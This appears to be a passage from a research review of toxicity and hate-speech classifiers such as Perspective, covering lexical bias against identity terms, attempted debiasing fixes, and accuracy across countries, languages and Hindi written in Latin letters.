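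*JuICE* (2026), which Prabhakaran also co-wrote, uses a much stricter rule, keeping a cultural or linguistic error only if every human who checked it agreed. Two native speakers and two language models looked for these errors in AI-written stories, ideas and advice for readers in the US, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For example, a model might describe jasmine as a pleasant city smell in a story set in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals. The 7,470 errors that remained are relatively safe to rely on, but one person could veto an error that mattered to the other. The researchers say their labels are not a single authoritative truth, and note that most of their raters came from university communities.

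Written rules can reduce the influence of personal taste, but people still have to interpret them. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across cultures, raters judged whether an answer enabled harm in the legal and social context of their own country, and consulted a written standard in borderline cases. The four members of the Indian English panel were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic, from three states. The group was varied but too small to represent India, where about four in five people are Hindu.

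Evidence from 2026 is discouraging about replacing local raters with language models, which would cost less. Saakyan and colleagues asked four fairly small models to predict how each cultural group would rate a text. On the D3CODE comments, the models did not consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe". *JuICE* tested stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The best scored 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reported errors that are correct. The score is low partly because of a strict rule under which a model loses marks for reporting an error that only one of the two native speakers accepted. Even so, no model found more than 48% of the errors that humans had spotted. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still need local people to check them.

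*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates disagreements that arise because raters misunderstood the task, because they interpreted an unclear policy differently, or because groups have different priorities. Better instructions can help with the first two. Only the third, a real difference in values, forces a developer to choose whose view should prevail. The 2021 survey can't show which kind lay behind a mixed rating.

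Davani and colleagues point out that following a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised people within it. Dalits, for instance, would be a minority in any representative sample of Indians, so a majority vote could overrule them on whether a caste insult is offensive. Davani and colleagues recommend working directly with communities and relying on international human rights protections, as well as recruiting more varied raters.

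## Tests on labelled posts

Ghosh and colleagues had to train their own classifier in order to test one on posts that people had already labelled as toxic or not. They had no labelled tweets from their seven countries and no access to Perspective's training data, so they used comments that Jigsaw had published.

### Retraining a classifier

Prabhakaran and colleagues took DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on a large body of text to learn general patterns of English, and trained it further to predict toxicity. The training comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites. Jigsaw had released them with toxicity ratings for a 2019 competition, and the researchers counted a rating of 0.5 or more as toxic.

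They then repeated phase 1 with the new model's scores. This produced 150 words, including "liberal", "muslim" and "commie", all of which they had also found with Perspective's scores. The overlap suggests that the method finds more than the quirks of a single model. However, Jigsaw supplied training data for both models, so they could easily share faults.

The authors analysed the 120 words that appeared in at least 10 toxic and 10 non-toxic comments. Three of their five measures are types of AUC. If you pick one toxic and one non-toxic comment at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the toxic one the higher score. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The three types differ in which of the two comments contains the word:

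| Measure | Toxic comment | Non-toxic comment | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | has the word | has the word | The model can't separate abusive from harmless uses |
| BPSN-AUC | lacks the word | has the word | Over-flagging |
| BNSP-AUC | has the word | lacks the word | Missed abuse |

The other two measures, called equality gaps, compare comments with the same label. The non-toxic gap compares non-toxic comments that contain the word with non-toxic comments that don't. If the word makes no difference, a comment containing it will score higher than one without it half the time, and the gap is 0. The average gap was 0.25, so non-toxic comments containing one of the words outscored other non-toxic comments about 75% of the time. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because non-toxic comments about Muslims or liberals may more often be borderline. A comment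 rated 0.4 counted as non-toxic, but a good model should still score it above a comment rated 0.

The average BPSN-AUC was 0.88 and the average BNSP-AUC was 0.98, so the model's main fault with these words was over-flagging. But the 10-comment rule made missed abuse hard to find, because it would exclude slurs that rarely appear in the comments, which are the ones a model is most likely to miss.

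### Three attempted fixes

Prabhakaran and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the bias. *Deletion* removes every training comment that contains one of the words and retrains the model. *Substitution* keeps the comments but replaces the words with a placeholder. *Balance-and-tune* trains the finished model further on a subset in which each word appears in equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

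| | BPSN-AUC | BNSP-AUC | Non-toxic gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Deletion | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Substitution | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Balance-and-tune | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Deletion and substitution considerably lowered F1, which here reflects both missed toxic comments and harmless comments wrongly flagged. They also made most of the bias measures slightly worse. The AUC for all comments fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 and 0.96, so these models still ranked comments well. Much of the loss in F1 probably came from scores shifting relative to the threshold, and a new threshold might have recovered some of it. Balance-and-tune barely lowered performance but did little to reduce bias.

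The results by cluster show where the gains fell:

| Cluster | BPSN-AUC before | Deletion | Substitution | Balance-and-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 (mostly identity terms) | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| C1 (plain insults) | 0.71 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| C2 (weaker insults and some local slurs) | 0.83 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| C3 (words with little effect) | 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |

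C1's low starting value means that the model quite often scored a harmless comment containing a word like "morons" above a toxic comment without one. All three fixes reduced this problem, which would benefit someone who quotes an insult to object to it. They did little for the identity terms in C0, where over-flagging is the greater concern, and two made over-flagging there worse.

C0 also had less room to improve, because it started with a better-than-average value. The model still treated C0's words differently from C3's, with a non-toxic gap of 0.27 for C0 and 0.12 for C3.

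### Where the bias came from

After the target words were deleted or replaced, none of the labelled comments used to train the model contained them, yet its scores were still biased against them. Ghosh and colleagues infer that the bias probably comes from DistilBERT, which had learned associations between words before its training on toxicity. This is plausible because other researchers had found social biases in pretrained models, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations.

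Some of the words occur more often in hostile discussions. A harmless comment about Muslims may share other words with hostile ones, and the model could score it higher because of those words even if "muslim" had no effect.

Related words may also have stayed in the training data. Pretrained models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, so what a model learns from comments about mosques can affect how it scores comments about Muslims. The bias would then come from the toxicity labels, with pretraining supplying only the knowledge that the words are related.

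Deletion also removed many of the model's clearest examples of abuse, because the word list included common insults. This could make the model worse at judging comments in general. The authors don't report deleting the same number of comments at random, which would have shown how much this loss mattered, or training a model without pretraining, which would have tested their explanation directly. They also give no margins of error, although many of the changes are 0.02 or smaller.

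Better data may still help, even though balance-and-tune failed. That method only reused comments already in the dataset, whereas Dixon and colleagues had reduced bias by adding new harmless passages.

The experiment is also weak evidence about geographic bias. The comments came from news sites, not from social media in India or Nigeria, and local raters did not label them.

### Performance by country

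Lwowski and colleagues compared places within the United States. They labelled 14,090 tweets, selected largely by keyword, from 15 cities in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and tested five types of model. Average F1 ranged from 0.588 in Houston to 0.715 in Detroit. The models flagged 15.4% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.2% in standard American English. However, a city's share of Black or Hispanic residents did not predict its rate of false positives. Local topics seemed to matter more. In cities near the Mexican border, for example, many of the tweets the best model missed were racist tweets about migrants.

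The most useful international evidence comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026). They drew 540,000 tweets for labelling from all 375 million posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, including 45,000 each from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, and 45,000 in each of eight languages. Three native speakers classified each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. Their agreement was only moderate, and the first author reviewed every tweet that any of them had marked as hateful.

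Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion. Calling someone a fool, for example, is offensive but not hate speech. The researchers therefore tested Perspective's "identity attack" score rather than the toxicity score that the 2021 paper audited.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured performance by average precision. They ranked the tweets from highest score to lowest, calculated at each hateful tweet what share of the tweets so far were hateful, and averaged those shares. A perfect model gets 1, while a random order gets roughly the share of hateful tweets in the sample, which was 0.006 in India and 0.002 in the other three countries.

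*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, used 20,000 tweets per country from the same day and a broader definition that included attacks on political groups. The 2026 results use only the 30,000 tweets per country that the researchers drew at random, because the other 15,000 over-represent popular tweets.

| Country | Hateful tweets in 30,000 (2026) | Average precision of the best specialised model (2026) | Perspective's average precision (*HateDay*) |
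|---|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Kenya | 59 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| United States | 52 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the 2026 tests, Perspective was the best of these models everywhere except the United States, where an open-source model beat it.

India has the highest scores by a wide margin in both papers, whereas the United States should have the highest if Perspective simply worked worse outside the West. The other three countries have too few hateful tweets for the small differences between them to mean much.

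India's lead is partly due to hateful tweets being about three times as common in its sample as in the American one. A model that caught half of the hateful tweets in every country and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 84 hateful tweets and 298 others in the Indian sample, so 22% of its flags would be correct. In the American sample it would flag 26 hateful tweets and 299 others, so only 8% would be correct, even though its error rates are the same in both countries.

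Lexical bias might even improve a model's test results in India. In *HateDay*, 41% of hateful Indian tweets attacked people for their religion, and most of those were Islamophobic. A model that raises the toxicity score of any sentence containing "muslims" would rank many of these tweets near the top, along with some harmless ones. Neither paper breaks the errors down by word, so this is only a possibility, but a model could perform fairly well in India and still over-flag in the way Ghosh and colleagues found.

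Testing Perspective on hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity, also makes it look less accurate than it would on toxicity. In the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among those it ranked highest. The test counts the offensive tweets as errors, although a toxicity classifier should score them highly.

The country results therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2021 paper's claim, which was about particular words. They are evidence against the broader idea that Perspective performs worse in every non-Western country. That evidence calls for some caution because the samples cover one day and the researchers could use profile locations to determine a country for only about a quarter of users.

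The results for Nigeria show how fragile such comparisons can be. In *HateDay*, an open-source model built for Nigeria scored 0.31, more than three times Perspective's score, which seemed to strongly support using local training data. The 2026 tests again included a Nigerian model, but Perspective scored higher, at only 0.05. The reversal may be due to the new definition of hate speech or the small number of hateful tweets.

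The evidence of a gap between languages is stronger. Perspective's average precision in 2026 was 0.31 for French and 0.28 for Spanish, but 0.08 for both Arabic and Indonesian and 0.02 for Turkish. The frequency of hate speech can't explain the difference between French and Turkish, whose samples contained 181 and 151 hateful tweets. However, Perspective did not officially support Turkish, and English scored only 0.11, below the other four European languages.

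Tonneau and colleagues also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and reported its results by language. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets but also wrongly flagged many others. Its instructions may have been partly responsible, because they counted attacks based on caste, age or disability as hate speech, while the human labellers' list of protected characteristics did not include these.

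A model with low average precision can still be useful to moderators. Across the eight languages, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so moderators could find that half by reading only those tweets. The researchers simulated this kind of review with the number of moderators that Twitter had reported. In the simulation, review prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar protection. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is how much platforms spend on moderation. The simulation assumes that moderators act promptly and recognise every hateful tweet they review.

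Twitter itself removed few of the hateful tweets. Five months later, 50 of the 329 from the four countries were gone, including 4 of the 51 from Nigeria, and users had probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves.

### Hindi in Latin letters

The Hindi insult that Perspective scored at 0.10 in 2021 was in Latin letters, which many people use for informal Hindi online. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, but not Perspective, on Hindi written this way and on ten other languages.

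All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin is its founder and chief executive, Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is a senior adviser. They argue for judging a message by what it does instead of by the words it contains, an approach Tuteliq also works on. The tests used public data and none of the company's products.

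Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words, and others were harmless but looked hateful, such as a sentence quoting hate speech to condemn it. The table shows how well each system separated hateful sentences from harmless ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. For the keyword list and the native speakers, it gives a comparable measure, the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

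| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard (small) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard (larger) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The last three systems are guard models, which developers use to screen what people ask chatbots. The larger ones were much better than the small one in English and eight other languages, but not in Hindi and hardly in Arabic, so the more capable models widened the gap between languages. Latin letters can't fully explain the gap, since the toxicity classifier did best in Hindi, although its score of 0.64 is still poor.

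The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences, compared with 9% of the English ones. It wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sentences in Hindi and 26% in English, so an audit that checked only for over-flagging would have suggested that the model served Hindi speakers better. PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi.

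These results are consistent with the 2021 paper's concern about missed abuse, but they aren't a direct test of it because the hateful sentences contained no slurs. Sabadin and colleagues also built their sentences from templates and used the guard models outside their intended task.

### Repeating the audit after Perspective closes

Researchers can check the 2021 findings on Perspective itself until December 31, 2026. New users had to request access by February, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

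A team that already has access could still repeat phase 2 if it had the full word lists. The seven lists contain about 3,700 entries, and if 77% of those are nouns and names, testing each in 33 templates would take fewer than 100,000 requests. Phase 1 would be much harder because it needs scores for the 73 million tweets.

The results would be for a different model, though. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, note that the newer Perspective uses Charformer, an architecture that does not rely on a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Developers have adopted such designs partly to cope with unusual spellings and mixed scripts, so the new model may handle local slurs differently.

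Another obstacle is that Jigsaw retrains Perspective without announcing it. In the rescoring test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the later version of Perspective also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. If "Tamilian" scored lower today than in 2021, outsiders could not tell whether Jigsaw had corrected the score for that word or changed the model in some other way.

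Hartmann and colleagues have compiled an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the closure, it will help researchers check older studies that used those texts, but not run the template test, which needs scores for new sentences. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models, which would allow a full audit.

Otherwise, researchers will have to apply the 2021 method to another classifier, preferably one they can download and keep in a fixed version. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it might misjudge many of the same words. Some guard models take their definition of harm from a written prompt. An auditor would need to publish that prompt with the word list, because a different definition could change the scores.
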